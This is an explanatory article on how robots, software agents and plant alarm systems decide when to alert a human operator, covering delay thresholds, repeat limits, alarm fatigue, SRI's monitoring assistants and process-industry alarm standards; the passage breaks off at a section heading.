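# When an autonomous agent should alert its human operator: delay thresholds, repeat limits and alarm fatigue

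## The decision to alert, and its basic terms

Robots and software agents now carry out long tasks with little direction, but most still have an operator, a person in charge who can step in when something goes wrong. An operator may supervise one agent or a hundred. Monitoring software watches each agent for events, such as a wheel that stops turning or a program that crashes. For some events, it sends the operator an alert, a message meant to draw attention to the event. People in aviation, medicine and the process industries have argued for decades about which events should trigger one. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats human attention as a scarce resource and weighs the delay and distraction of interrupting the operator against the risk that an agent acting alone will make errors nobody can undo.

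Suppose a wheeled robot carrying parts across a warehouse stops moving. It can try to free itself, wait in case the obstacle is a person who will walk on, alert the operator while it keeps trying, or ask the operator what to do and take no action until an answer comes. The last option is the safest when the next move might send the robot down a staircase, but it is also the slowest if the operator is busy.

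Nav2, an open-source navigation package for robots, relies heavily on the first two. Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* lists four default recoveries: clearing the robot's obstacle maps (a faulty sensor may have filled them with obstacles that do not exist), spinning in place, waiting, and backing up. In one standard configuration, Nav2 retries the whole task six times before it reports failure to the program that gave the order. This gives a crowd time to disperse or a sensor time to start working again. Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* suggests contacting a human operator by email, text message or chat in cases of total failure.

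The software needs a rule for telling a stuck robot from a slow one. Nav2 uses a timer that raises an error if the robot has not covered a set distance within a set time. The same timer can set the delay threshold for an alert, which is how long a condition must last before the alert goes out. A short limit gets a stuck robot into recovery sooner, but a limit that is too short leaves it no time to manoeuvre around moving obstacles, according to the Nav2 documentation quoted in the forum question *Configuring the progress checker in Navigation2* (ninamwa, 2020).

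A delay threshold determines only when the system sends its first alert. If the monitor checks once a second and the robot stays stuck for five minutes, a rule that ignores earlier alerts sends 300 messages about one event. Designers therefore add a suppression interval, a period after each alert during which the system withholds similar ones.

### False alarms, unwanted alerts and missed events

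A false alarm reports a condition that does not exist, as when a broken wheel sensor reads zero and the operator gets a message that a moving robot has stopped. An unwanted alert is one that is not worth the interruption, whether it is true or false. For example, the robot may really have stopped for a colleague with a trolley, but be moving again by the time the operator has opened the camera feed. Most false alarms are unwanted, but many unwanted alerts are true, and a better sensor would not prevent those.

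Aviation has a similar pair of terms. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance from the US aviation regulator for makers of large aircraft, defines a false alert as an incorrect one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. A nuisance alert comes from a system that is working as designed, but is inappropriate or unnecessary for the condition. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) makes much the same distinction for the software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft breach the minimum spacing. Some of the software's alarms have no justification, and others are nuisances that are correct given how the system is configured.

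Whether an alert is false or just unwanted depends on how precisely its condition is defined. The forum user ninamwa had deliberately set a robot to a very low speed, and Nav2 kept aborting its journeys because it "fails to make progress". That error was true but unwanted if the condition is "moved less than the required distance in the time allowed", and false if the condition is "stuck". Two engineers could therefore report quite different false-alarm rates from the same log.

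The opposite error is a missed event, one that needed the operator but raised no alert. Robots miss events when they don't recognise their own failures. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot working alone on a rubbish-collection task sometimes dropped the object it was holding, did not notice, and kept rerunning its object detector. A delay threshold doesn't help in such cases, because the robot never detects the failure that would start the timer.

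### Interruption cost and alarm fatigue

Interruption cost is the time, errors and strain that an alert adds to what the operator was doing. It includes finding the right robot on the screen, working out what has happened to it, and then returning to the earlier task. The value of an alert is the benefit of drawing the operator's attention to something now, minus the interruption cost. Researchers at SRI International built this value into the design of their monitoring assistants.

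Alerts can also do harm later, by changing how people treat the alerts that follow. Alarm fatigue means slower, rarer or less careful responses to alerts after many that needed no action. Most of the evidence for it, and most of the confusion about what it is, comes from hospitals. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common definition, the dismissal of alerts because they are excessive or irrelevant, and examines 22 systematic reviews of electronic alerts to clinicians to see whether any had turned it into a measurement. Only one review gave an operational definition, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue.

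The most common measures in those reviews were the number of alerts and the share that clinicians accepted or overrode. Neither measure separates fatigue from good judgement, because an operator who dismisses 90 alerts out of 100 may be worn out or may be right that those 90 are worthless. Only three of the 22 reviews reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose a test that does separate the two, though nobody has yet validated it. Under their test, an operator is fatigued if the rate of appropriate responses shows a significant and sustained fall from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences.

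*Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reports that too many true alarms can cause alarm fatigue, as false alarms can. False alarms also reduce staff's confidence in the system until they disregard a real one. The FAA warns that frequent false or nuisance alerts in cockpits add to the crew's workload and may lead it to ignore a real alert. US certification rules, as reproduced by the FAA (2022), therefore require designers to prevent alerts that are "inappropriate or unnecessary".

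### Why rare faults make most alerts false

A detector can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor makes 10,000 checks on a robot, and in 10 of them something is wrong. The detector catches 99 percent of faults and misfires on 1 percent of normal checks. On average, it produces 9.9 true alerts from the 10 faults and 99.9 false alerts from the 9,990 normal checks. The operator receives about 110 alerts, and each has a 9 percent chance of being real.

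The general formula for the share of true alerts is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of checks with a real fault, *d* the detection rate and *f* the misfire rate. When *p* is tiny, *f* dominates. Raising detection from 99 to 100 percent in this example barely moves the result. Cutting misfires from 1 percent to 0.1 percent brings true alerts to about half of the total, and cutting them to 0.01 percent brings them to about 91 percent.

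At one check a second, 10,000 checks take a little under three hours. This robot would alert the operator every minute and a half, and ten such robots would together do so every nine seconds, even though the detector is 99 percent accurate.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997) that car collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly give false alarms. The problem is more extreme in computer security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation in which only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of the same problem for people who flag coding agents' actions for human review.

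One remedy is to require two checks in a row to show the fault before alerting. If misfires were independent of one another, two in a row would occur on 0.01 percent of normal checks, and the same 10,000 cases would yield about 10 true alerts and one false one. This reduction in false alerts is the statistical case for a delay threshold. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because the cause of a misfire, such as mud on a lens, can still be there at the second check. Waiting for that check also delays help for a robot that really is stuck.

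### Waiting or alerting: an illustration

Whether an alert is worth that time depends on the effect of the delay. Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* describes the tradeoff for collision warnings. An earlier alert gives the driver more time to respond, but it is more likely to be unnecessary, either because a sensor erred or because the hazard later goes away. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates this tradeoff.

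Interrupting the operator does 60 units of harm, and the robot recovers by itself within 10 seconds in 80 percent of cases. For simplicity, this example ignores the operator's response time and counts the full 10 seconds of delay even when the robot frees itself sooner. Alerting at once then always does 60 units of harm. Waiting does the harm of a 10-second delay, plus an expected 12 units (0.2 × 60) from the one-in-five chance that the robot has to interrupt the operator anyway.

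If each second of delay does 2 units of harm, the total harm from waiting is 20 + 12 = 32 units, and the robot should wait. At 10 units a second, the total is 100 + 12 = 112, and it should alert at once. The two choices are equally good at 4.8 units a second. In general, waiting is better when the harm done during the wait is less than the harm of interrupting the operator multiplied by the chance of recovery.

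When delay does enough harm, a full 10-second wait is unjustified no matter how good the robot is at freeing itself. At 2 units of harm a second, waiting is worthwhile even if the robot recovers only 40 percent of the time, because the break-even point is one in three. At 10 units a second, the wait alone does 100 units of harm, so even a robot certain to recover should alert the operator sooner.

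Adding the operator's response time back in can reverse the answer. Suppose the operator takes 10 seconds to act, and harm continues at 10 units a second until then. With delay still counted in full, the total for alerting at once is 60 + 100 = 160 units. The expected total for waiting first is 132 units: 100 for the wait, plus a one-in-five chance of a further 160. Waiting is now better, because an early alert to a slow operator usually interrupts them for a robot that will be free before help arrives. This holds only while harm builds up steadily. If the robot is standing in rising water, the wait and the response must both finish before the water reaches the electronics, so a slow operator is a reason to alert sooner.

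### The quantities that are hard to know

The arithmetic is easy, and the inputs are not. The chance of recovery varies with the kind of failure. Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRoboCritic*, studied robot arms under the direct control of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, across 12 sets of manipulation tasks. The model put right 38.9 percent of its failed actions within ten further actions, and 57.7 percent by the end of the episode. It recovered less often from failures of alignment, such as a part that does not line up with its socket, than from failed grasps. Put 38.9 percent into the illustration in place of 80, at 2 units of harm a second, and the cost of waiting rises from 32 to about 57, almost level with an immediate alert. (The study counted actions rather than seconds, so this shows only how sensitive the answer is.)

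Those figures also imply that the longer a failure lasts, the less likely it is to be resolved. Of the failures still open after ten actions, only about 31 percent were resolved in the remaining actions. A robot still stuck at that point is more likely to be one that will never free itself, which is a good reason for a delay threshold to expire rather than reset.

The harm of delay is even harder to estimate, because it has to be weighed against the harm of interrupting someone. An idle survey robot loses some coverage, while one stopped across a fire exit blocks an escape route, yet its motion sensors give the same readings in both places. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, note that late requests can lead to anything from longer downtime to unrecoverable failures. Somebody has to decide how many seconds of each kind of delay justify one interruption,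 and engineers often do this without discussion when they pick a timer's default value.

The robot usually has the least information about the operator. An alert that carries a penalty of 10 units during a quiet spell may carry one of 200 while the same person is steering another machine out of trouble. If the system can detect when the operator is busy, it can defer the alert until a better moment, usually with a maximum wait. The operator's help may also fail, a possibility the illustration left out. Jiang and colleagues point out that novices may not understand the robot well enough to guide it, that experts do not always choose the best moment or strategy, and that earlier research found interventions that were unnecessary or made matters worse. Their robot therefore learns from past missions to estimate how much progress it would make alone and how much it would make with help from a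 particular operator in a particular place.

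## SRI's monitoring assistants: delay thresholds and limits on repeats

SRI International, a research institute in California, built two monitoring programs, both called Execution Assistants, around the value of an alert. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes both and gives the default settings for several of their timers. The first served commanders of Army small units, who direct up to several hundred soldiers and vehicles spread over a wide area. The second watched a few ground and air robots that patrolled an area and chased moving targets.

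In the Army version, the assistant alerted people, who made the decisions. The robot version also alerted the robots' control software, which could change course or drop a task without human approval.

### Checking reports against a plan

Both assistants start from a machine-readable plan that sets out who should be where, by what time, and what to do if certain things happen. Position reports and sightings arrive continuously, at a dozen or more a second in the Army version, and the assistant compares them with the plan. For example, a platoon on a hilltop is a problem only if the plan has it somewhere else.

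Even "in position" needs a definition. Wilkins and colleagues use the example of a ten-person squad due at a place called Objective Golf at 07:00. Averaging the ten positions to locate the squad can mislead. If the squad is strung out around a long bend in the road, the average falls in a field where nobody is standing. A soldier who has stopped far behind with a working GPS unit also pulls the average away from the rest of the squad. The right measure depends on the task too, since one soldier at Golf is enough to observe a valley, while an attack may need all ten.

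The designers therefore gave each type of mission its own checks. They used Army field manuals to list 62 types, and implemented 37. The Army assistant took several person-months to build, most of them spent learning from experts and modelling what they knew. Adapting it to robots took about one person-week. *Airlift Mission Monitoring and Dynamic Rescheduling* (Wilkins, Smith and colleagues, 2008) describes a later prototype that used the same framework, for managers of US Air Force transport flights.

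### The value of information and the value of an alert

An assistant that alerts on every departure from the plan soon becomes a nuisance. To decide which departures to mention, Wilkins and colleagues distinguish the value of information from the value of an alert. The value of information is how much it helps someone make a decision, which is zero if they already know it. The value of an alert also depends on what they are paying attention to and how disruptive the interruption would be. The two values would be equal for an operator with unlimited attention.

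The value of a piece of information and the value of alerting the operator to it usually rise and fall together, but either can be high while the other is low. Suppose a warehouse operator is steering one robot back from the edge of a loading dock when a second robot finds a route that would save ten minutes. The new route is valuable information, but an alert about it during the next half-minute would be harmful.

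In the opposite case, the operator learns at nine that a lift is out of service, and at eleven starts sending a robot to it. A reminder contains nothing new, but it is well worth an interruption. Wilkins and colleagues describe the general case, in which the user has had the information for some time, needs it for an upcoming decision, and may have forgotten it or be acting as if unaware of it. A system that ranks messages only by how new or important their content is would get both cases wrong.

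Recent work on robot failure detectors shows the same gap. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restarted simulated robot arms from saved moments in a task and compared the results of different responses. The detectors passed conventional tests of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. But in all 15 comparisons with never intervening, stopping and resetting the robot at each alarm failed to make the task take less time. A needless reset throws away an attempt that would have succeeded, and those losses outweighed the time saved by stopping bad attempts early. The resets were automatic and interrupted nobody, so the results are only weak evidence about human operators, but they do show that a detector can perform well on accuracy and timing without its alarms being worth acting on.

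### Priority classes instead of calculated values

If an alert has a value, software could in principle calculate it. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, had already worked out how to do this for email at Microsoft Research. For a message that has just arrived, their rule comes down to

net value = *r* × *t* − *c*

where *r* is the expected loss for each minute the message goes unread, *t* is the expected time until the person would look at the inbox anyway, and *c* is the expected cost of interrupting them now. The system sends an alert when the result is positive. It estimates *r* from the text of the message, and *c* from clues to what the person is doing, such as their calendar, their typing and the sound in the room.

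Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message has a one-in-four chance of being urgent, and that each minute of delay loses 8 units if it is urgent and nothing if it is routine. Then *r* is 2 units a minute. Suppose also that there is an 80 percent chance that the person is concentrating, and that an interruption loses 50 units if they are and nothing if they are not. Then *c* is 40 units. If the person normally checks the inbox within 15 minutes, an alert prevents a loss of at most 30 units but causes one of 40, so the system should stay silent. If they will not look for half an hour, the alert prevents a loss of 60 units, so the system should send it.

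Wilkins and colleagues knew of formal methods for valuing information but decided against them because nobody could list all of a commander's options and put a number on each outcome. A commander might, for instance, be worrying about how the international press will report the operation, which the software has no information about. Experts also disagree about what matters. Wilkins and colleagues argue that under those conditions, a precise figure from an inaccurate model creates a false sense of security.

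They also point out that the assistant only decides whether to send an alert and which of a few ways to present it, so an exact value would rarely change what it does. They compare this to a driver ignoring the fuel gauge after deciding whether the car needs a refill before the destination. The assistants therefore sort alerts into classes. The Army version has the four that soldiers already used, from "flash" for threats to life down to "routine", and the robot version has three. Each class can have its own colour, text size or sound, and in a fast-moving situation the assistant could show only the highest class.

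In practice, the calculated approach still depends on someone judging how much an interruption disrupts a person who is concentrating. Classes make that judgement easier to see and correct, but ranking them doesn't account for the combined importance of several alerts. Five routine alerts might together justify an interruption that none of them justifies alone.

### Thresholds for lateness, distance and silence

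Both assistants implement these ideas with a few settings. The defaults below apply unless the user or the plan changes them.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lateness | 30 seconds | No schedule alert until a unit is this late |
| Distance out of position | 150 metres | No position alert until a unit is this far from where it should be |
| Silence from a robot | 5 seconds | No alert about missing status reports until the gap is this long |
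| Suppression, hostile forces | 90 seconds | Withholds alerts of the same type about the same hostile forces |
| Suppression, friendly units | 120 seconds | Withholds alerts of the same type about the same friendly units |
| Expiry | 12 minutes | Stops a past alert from holding back new ones |

The SRI paper describes news that a unit is 20 seconds late as having no significant value. A plan can lower the delay threshold for alerts to, say, 10 seconds for a mission that depends on close timing, where the same news would matter. Because the threshold is stored with the mission, the commander doesn't have to change it by hand in the middle of an operation.

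The 150-metre threshold is a limit on distance, while the others are limits on time. It therefore misses a unit that stays 140 metres off its route for an hour but catches one that briefly strays 160 metres. Designers can require a deviation to be both large and lasting, although this delays the alert for a unit that is badly lost.

The five-second limit suits the robots' reporting rate. Each robot sends its state twice a second, so an alert means about ten messages in a row are missing. A weak radio link may often drop one or two, but ten suggest a fault in the robot or the network. Wilkins and colleagues found these alerts useful because people took considerably longer to notice a silent robot without them. The alerts also don't depend on the robot detecting its own failure, but they miss a faulty robot that keeps reporting normal operation.

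The settings came from discussion with military experts and experience with the software. Wilkins and colleagues give no calculation of how much their delays reduce false alarms, though process-plant engineers have since developed the mathematics for this.

### What happens after the first alert

In addition to the suppression interval and the expiry time, a third rule has the assistant compare a continuing threat with the last alert about it. Suppose that, at the default settings, the assistant alerts a commander at 10:00 to eight hostile vehicles 900 metres from one of the platoons. Until 10:01:30 it withholds further alerts of the same type about them. From then until 10:12 it sends another only if the vehicles have come significantly closer or significantly increased in number. After 10:12 the first alert has expired, so the vehicles can trigger a new one even if they have not moved.

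The expiry time exists because people forget. After twelve minutes of fighting, a commander may well have lost track of eight stationary vehicles, so a reminder is useful again even though nothing has changed. An expiry time is a rough way to handle the case of the broken lift, where old information deserves a new alert. The assistant uses only elapsed time and can't detect whether the commander has forgotten.

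These rules assume, as Wilkins and colleagues state, that a user who has recently received an alert is aware of what it said. The assistant has almost no information about the user's state of mind beyond the record of past alerts and events. Wilkins and colleagues wanted a model of how busy the user was, but did not have one. So although disruption to the user is central to their definition of an alert's value, the assistant accounts for it mainly through a rule about how recently similar alerts went out.

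That assumption fails when someone misses the first message. For two minutes after an alert about a friendly-fire risk, the assistant assigns no value to repeating it. If the commander was on the radio when the alert arrived, the assistant won't repeat it when a repeat would help most. Asking users to acknowledge the most serious alerts, and repeating only those that get no answer, would solve this but give users one more thing to do.

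#### Problems that get worse

A fixed suppression interval works poorly for a problem that keeps growing. A platoon drifting from its route will be 150 metres off, then 300, then 450, and each distance is technically new information. The assistants therefore pair many thresholds with either a ratio or a list of further thresholds, so the deviation has to grow by a set amount before they send another alert. They generally give repeats a lower priority than the first alert.

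An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a ratio. Suppose the platoon drifts at one metre a second for 20 minutes. An alert every 150 metres would produce eight messages. If the distance has to double each time, the commander gets four, at 150, 300, 600 and 1,200 metres. The doubling rule sends alerts most often early on, when the platoon could still turn back easily, and less often once the commander has had several warnings.

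#### Merging related alerts

When several alerts concern parts of the same unit, the assistant can merge them into one about the whole unit. If three squads of a platoon fall behind schedule, the commander needs to know that the platoon is late. Horvitz and colleagues argue more generally that the benefits of several messages add up, while the disruption from one longer interruption grows more slowly. To use invented figures, suppose three messages are worth 20 units each and a separate interruption for each one causes 40 units of disruption. None is worth sending alone, but together they are worth 60 and justify a single interruption that causes 45. Horvitz and colleagues caution that messages arriving one after another often concern the same matter, so a simple sum overstates their value. If one blocked road delays all three squads, the alerts are worth merging but shouldn't be counted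 as three separate problems.

Two types of alert could still have overwhelmed the user, so the designers changed the conditions that trigger them. Before and during a battle, sensors report many hostile movements near friendly units. The assistant groups all hostile forces close enough to threaten a unit and alerts the user only when the group becomes significantly stronger or its nearest member moves significantly closer.

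The other case was friendly fire. Friendly units are often within range of one another's weapons, so an alert based on range alone would be almost constant. The Army already assigns each unit an area with boundaries, and the assistant normally doesn't alert while two units stay inside their own areas. It alerts when one crosses into the other's area and is within range. A timer could not have filtered out the unwanted alerts, because the units really were within range and stayed there.

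### The robot alerts

The robot assistant issues nine kinds of alert. A waypoint is one of the points that make up a robot's route.

| Alert | Condition |
|---|---|
| At-goal | The robot has reached its current waypoint |
| Stuck | The robot has stopped making progress before reaching its waypoint |
| Divergent | The robot is moving away from its waypoint |
| No-status | The robot has stopped reporting its state |
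| Target-visible | A target is within range of the robot's sensors |
| Lost-target | The robot has lost track of the target it was pursuing |
| Target-gone | The target has left the robot's assigned sector |
| Collision | The robot expects to hit a nearby object in the next few seconds |
| Handoff | The robot has passed a task to a teammate or accepted one |

The version that took a person-week had only the first five. At-goal and Handoff usually report that things are going well, which can help support the decision to carry on with the plan.

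Stuck is one of the easiest of the nine to get wrong, although it looks like the simplest. A robot turning on the spot gets no closer to its waypoint, but it may need the turn to reach it. A robot that has lost its GPS position may have paused deliberately while its receiver finds the satellites again. A timer based only on distance covered can't distinguish either case from a robot with jammed wheels. Wilkins and colleagues conclude that the assistant should allow time for turns and steering adjustments to finish, and for GPS to reconnect, before it treats the robot as stuck or divergent.

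It is better to give each cause of delay its own limit than to set one long threshold for all of them. If a turn takes up to 8 seconds and waiting for GPS takes up to 40 (both figures invented), a single threshold would have to exceed 40 seconds to avoid false alarms, and a robot with jammed wheels would wait all that time for help. Separate limits could be a few seconds for a robot that should be driving, about ten for one that is turning, and 45 for one waiting for GPS. Every cause needs a limit, including waiting for GPS, because otherwise the assistant would never report a robot whose antenna had broken off.

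Divergent alerts need similar care. The assistant compares the robot's current position with its position at the last progress check. If the robot has the same waypoint but is now further from it, an alert may be worthwhile. How soon to issue it depends partly on speed, since a faster robot can stray further in the same time.

### Tracing a lost target

The robot version sends alerts to two kinds of recipient, the controller and the human, and each can have its own delay thresholds and repeat limits. The Lost-target alert shows why. Suppose a patrolling robot spots an intruder and starts a pursuit, following the target and searching for it whenever it slips out of view. Then the target goes behind a building.

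| Time | The robot's software | The human operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The target disappears from the sensors | Receives nothing |
| Within 1 second | The assistant tells the controller, which adjusts its sensors and heads for the last sighting | Receives nothing |
| 1 to 10 seconds | The controller searches, recalculating its waypoint and heading twice a second | Receives nothing |
| 10 seconds | The waiting period ends; the software drops the pursuit and goes back to patrolling | Receives one alert |

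The ten seconds are illustrative, as Wilkins and colleagues say only that the interval is adjustable. They do report the one-second detection and the two recalculations a second. If the robot finds the target again after six seconds, the operator gets no alert.

When the robot loses sight of its target, the controller needs that information immediately because it can respond right away, and each second of delay makes the target harder to find. The operator can do little in the first few seconds except watch the robot search. Wilkins and colleagues say the same of the higher-level software that decides which task the robot should pursue. If that software reacted immediately, the robot would abandon the chase every time the target passed behind a tree.

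How long an agent should wait before reporting a lost target depends on what the operator could do to help. A target walking at 1.5 metres a second could be anywhere within 15 metres of the last sighting after ten seconds, and within 30 metres after twenty, which is four times the area. An operator who can send a second robot round the other side of the building should therefore hear sooner than one who can only take note. Some users may want to hear only about the first sighting, and others about every disappearance.

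Alerts to software also take processor time, and the robots could spare only 20 percent of theirs for control and monitoring. In a team of three, each robot had to handle at least six state reports every second. Wilkins and colleagues therefore also filtered what reached the controller. For example, when several reports from one robot piled up, the assistant read only the latest.

### The evaluation

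Wilkins and colleagues tested the Army assistant on a military simulator with detailed models of vehicles and sensors. Their main scenario lasted 13.5 hours, but only the last 90 minutes ran in full detail. During those 90 minutes, more than 45,000 events reached the assistant's first stage, which discards reports that concern irrelevant units or show no significant change. It passed on 13,000 for comparison with the plan. The number of resulting alerts depended on the level of command.

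| Level | Size | Alerts | Of which top priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 400–600 | 78 | 26 |
| Company | About 100 | 36 | 14 |
| Platoon | About 30 | 7 | 2 |

Of the battalion's 78 alerts over the full 13.5 hours, 73 came in the last 90 minutes, or about one every 74 seconds. The company commander received one about every two and a half minutes and the platoon leader one about every 13 minutes. The alert types listed for the battalion add up to 74, and the paper does not explain the missing four.

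Averages understate how closely alerts can cluster. In one sample from the simulation, the battalion commander received four alerts within about two minutes. At 08:04, hostile activity at a decision point triggered a contingency plan. At 08:05, the commander received a report of eight enemy vehicles on a monitored route, a top-priority warning that a platoon had strayed close to a friendly unit, and a report that the nearest threat to another platoon was now 450 metres away. The company commander received only the friendly-fire warning during those two minutes. Seven minutes earlier, the company's assistant had reported that the same platoon was a kilometre from its route.

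One alert every 74 seconds is a heavy load if each takes any thought. A commander who spent 20 seconds on each would spend more than a quarter of those 90 minutes on them. Wilkins and colleagues considered the number reasonable for fast-paced action. They deliberately erred on the side of sending too many, arguing that cutting the number further would risk losing an alert that mattered.

Experts judged fewer than 10 percent of the alerts unwanted, and none of those were top priority. If that rate held for the battalion, at most seven of its 78 alerts were unwanted. Wilkins and colleagues contrast this rate with one from a 1997 study of a children's intensive care unit, where 86 percent of alarms were false. The comparison makes their system look better than it should, because the hospital figure is for false alarms and theirs is for unwanted alerts, and experts can set almost any threshold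 for calling an alert unwanted.

#### How far the evidence goes

The people who judged the alerts were not independent. In the paper's acknowledgements, Wilkins and colleagues thank two outside defence experts as the project's "primary collaborators and evaluators", and SRI's own staff took part in the analysis. People who helped decide what an alert is worth will tend to approve of alerts based on that decision. Wilkins and colleagues admit that such judgements are subjective and that other experts might prefer different alerts.

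They also conclude that the assistant reported all the important situations. Calculating a missed-event rate would require a list of the events that deserved an alert, made before anyone saw which ones got one, and the paper gives no such list. It also doesn't compare different settings. The test supports the design as a whole, but a suppression interval of 30 seconds or five minutes might have worked as well as 90 seconds.

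There is less evidence for the robot version. Wilkins and colleagues ran it in simulation, then on two real robots that searched for and chased two others. They report that it caught all the important situations, detected events within a second and helped them find faults in the robots. They don't say how many alerts it gave or what share were unwanted, so the 10 percent figure applies only to the Army version.

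Nobody measured whether the alerts helped the people who received them, which is the largest gap in the work. Wilkins and colleagues had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would harm a user's performance or make them switch the assistant off. Later researchers have run tests with operators. For example, Jiang and colleagues had 20 people supervise a real robot with no alerts, with fixed thresholds and with a learned alert policy.

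*Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, reports two earlier experiments that show why such a test matters. In both, people with no experience of robots supervised a simulated team searching an office building for victims. In the first, 30 people each supervised six robots under three conditions: no alarms, a panel showing every robot in trouble, or one alarm at a time in order of arrival. The full panel cut the total time that faults went unattended from 1,210 seconds without alarms to 933. Operators also turned sooner to robots that had a victim in view. Yet they searched no more of the building, found no more victims and reported no less workload.

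The second experiment gave 30 people eight robots each. Faults varied in difficulty, and every condition had alarms. Operators with the full panel repaired 17.8 faults on average, while those who saw one alarm at a time, in order of arrival, repaired 15.7. But the full-panel group was more frustrated and overlooked 15 victims who had appeared on the robots' cameras, compared with 11 for the other group. Lewis and colleagues suggest that choosing which robot to help took attention away from looking for victims. All the alarms were true and concerned robots that needed help, so experts reading the log might well have approved them all.

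## Process-plant alarms: how delay timers and repeat rules work

SRI's designers chose their delays through discussion and experience, but engineers in refineries and chemical plants can calculate theirs because instruments measure the same temperatures, pressures, levels and flows every few seconds for years. When a measurement crosses a set limit, the control system raises an alarm in the control room.

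Three documents guide how plants manage these alarms. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) first issued its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The International Society of Automation (ISA) published an American standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and revised it in 2016. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted that standard for international use as IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, now in its second edition (2022). EEMUA released a fourth edition of its guide in late 2024, with terms aligned to the standards and new material on remote sites (Plant & Works Engineering, *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems*, 2024).

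ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Siemens, which makes control systems, therefore advises in its guide to the standard, *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), that engineers should not configure an alarm if the operator does not need to respond. SRI's At-goal alert, which reports that a robot has arrived, would usually fail that test.

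### Delays and deadbands

Plant engineers use the term "on-delay" for a delay threshold applied to a measurement that has crossed its limit. An off-delay keeps the alarm on until the measurement has been back to normal for a set time. A deadband keeps the alarm on until the measurement has moved back inside the limit by a set margin.

Suppose a tank has a high-level alarm at 80 percent full, and ripples move the reading between 79 and 81 percent. With no deadband, every ripple raises a new alarm. With a deadband of 5 percent, the alarm sounds once and clears only when the level drops below 75 percent. The deadband does not prevent or delay the first alarm. If the level settles at 77 percent, the alarm stays on indefinitely even though the tank is below its limit. IEC notes that deadbands and delays can leave an alarm active when its condition is false, or inactive when it is true.

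Siemens reproduces starting values from ISA-18.2, which engineers are meant to adjust.

| Measurement | On-delay or off-delay | Deadband (share of the instrument's range) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 15 seconds | 2% |
| Flow | 15 seconds | 5% |
| Temperature | 60 seconds | 1% |
| Level | 60 seconds | 5% |

Quantities that usually change slowly get the longer delays. A large tank rarely fills much in a minute, while pressure in a pipe can become dangerous in seconds. The length of the delay matters because it reduces the time the operator has to respond. If a tank's level rises by 1 percent a minute from an alarm limit of 90 percent, the operator has ten minutes before the tank overflows, and a 60-second delay leaves nine. An operator who needs nine and a half minutes to find and close the right valve will be too late. Lowering the limit to 88 percent restores the lost time, but the level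 will cross the lower limit more often in normal operation.

Siemens cites a study by an industry consortium in which delays and other configuration changes together cut operators' alarm load by 45 to 90 percent. It is unclear how much of that reduction came from the delays.

### The arithmetic of an on-delay

*Performance Assessment and Design for Univariate Alarm Systems* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2012) assesses an alarm on a single measurement by its false-alarm rate, missed-alarm rate and average delay. An on-delay lowers the false-alarm rate but increases the average delay, and a short calculation shows by how much.

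Suppose the system takes one sample a second, each sample crosses the limit with probability *p* regardless of earlier samples, and the alarm needs *n* crossings in a row. Let *E*(*n*) be the expected number of samples until it sounds. To reach *n* in a row, the system must first reach *n* − 1, which takes *E*(*n* − 1) samples on average, and then take one more. That sample crosses the limit with probability *p*, and the alarm sounds. Otherwise the count returns to zero and the whole wait starts again. So

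*E*(*n*) = *E*(*n* − 1) + 1 + (1 − *p*) *E*(*n*)

which rearranges to *E*(*n*) = (*E*(*n* − 1) + 1) / *p*. Starting from *E*(0) = 0 and applying this *n* times gives

*E*(*n*) = (1 − *pⁿ*) / ((1 − *p*) *pⁿ*)

In the table below, noise pushes 5 percent of samples over the limit during normal running, a clear fault pushes 90 percent over, and a faint fault pushes 50 percent over.

| Crossings needed in a row | Average wait for a false alarm (*p* = 0.05) | Average time to detect a clear fault (*p* = 0.9) | Average time to detect a faint fault (*p* = 0.5) |
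|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 7 minutes | 2.3 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 3 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 3.7 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 4 | 47 hours | 5.2 seconds | 30 seconds |

Requiring three crossings in a row instead of one makes false alarms about 420 times rarer and delays the alarm by 2.6 seconds when a clear fault occurs. False alarms fall this much for so little delay because the probability of three crossings in a row is *p*³, which is 0.000125 when *p* is 0.05 but 0.729 when *p* is 0.9.

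One false alarm every 2 hours 20 minutes per measurement becomes one every 84 seconds for an operator watching 100 such measurements. Requiring a fourth crossing lengthens that interval to 28 minutes, but it delays the alarm for each clear fault by another second and a half.

The faint fault takes much longer to detect, because any sample on the safe side of the limit resets the count. When the alarm requires ten consecutive crossings, the system takes about 19 seconds on average to detect the clear fault and 34 minutes to detect the faint one. A long on-delay can therefore make the system miss an intermittent problem, even one that puts the measurement over its limit half the time.

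#### The same formula for clearing an alarm

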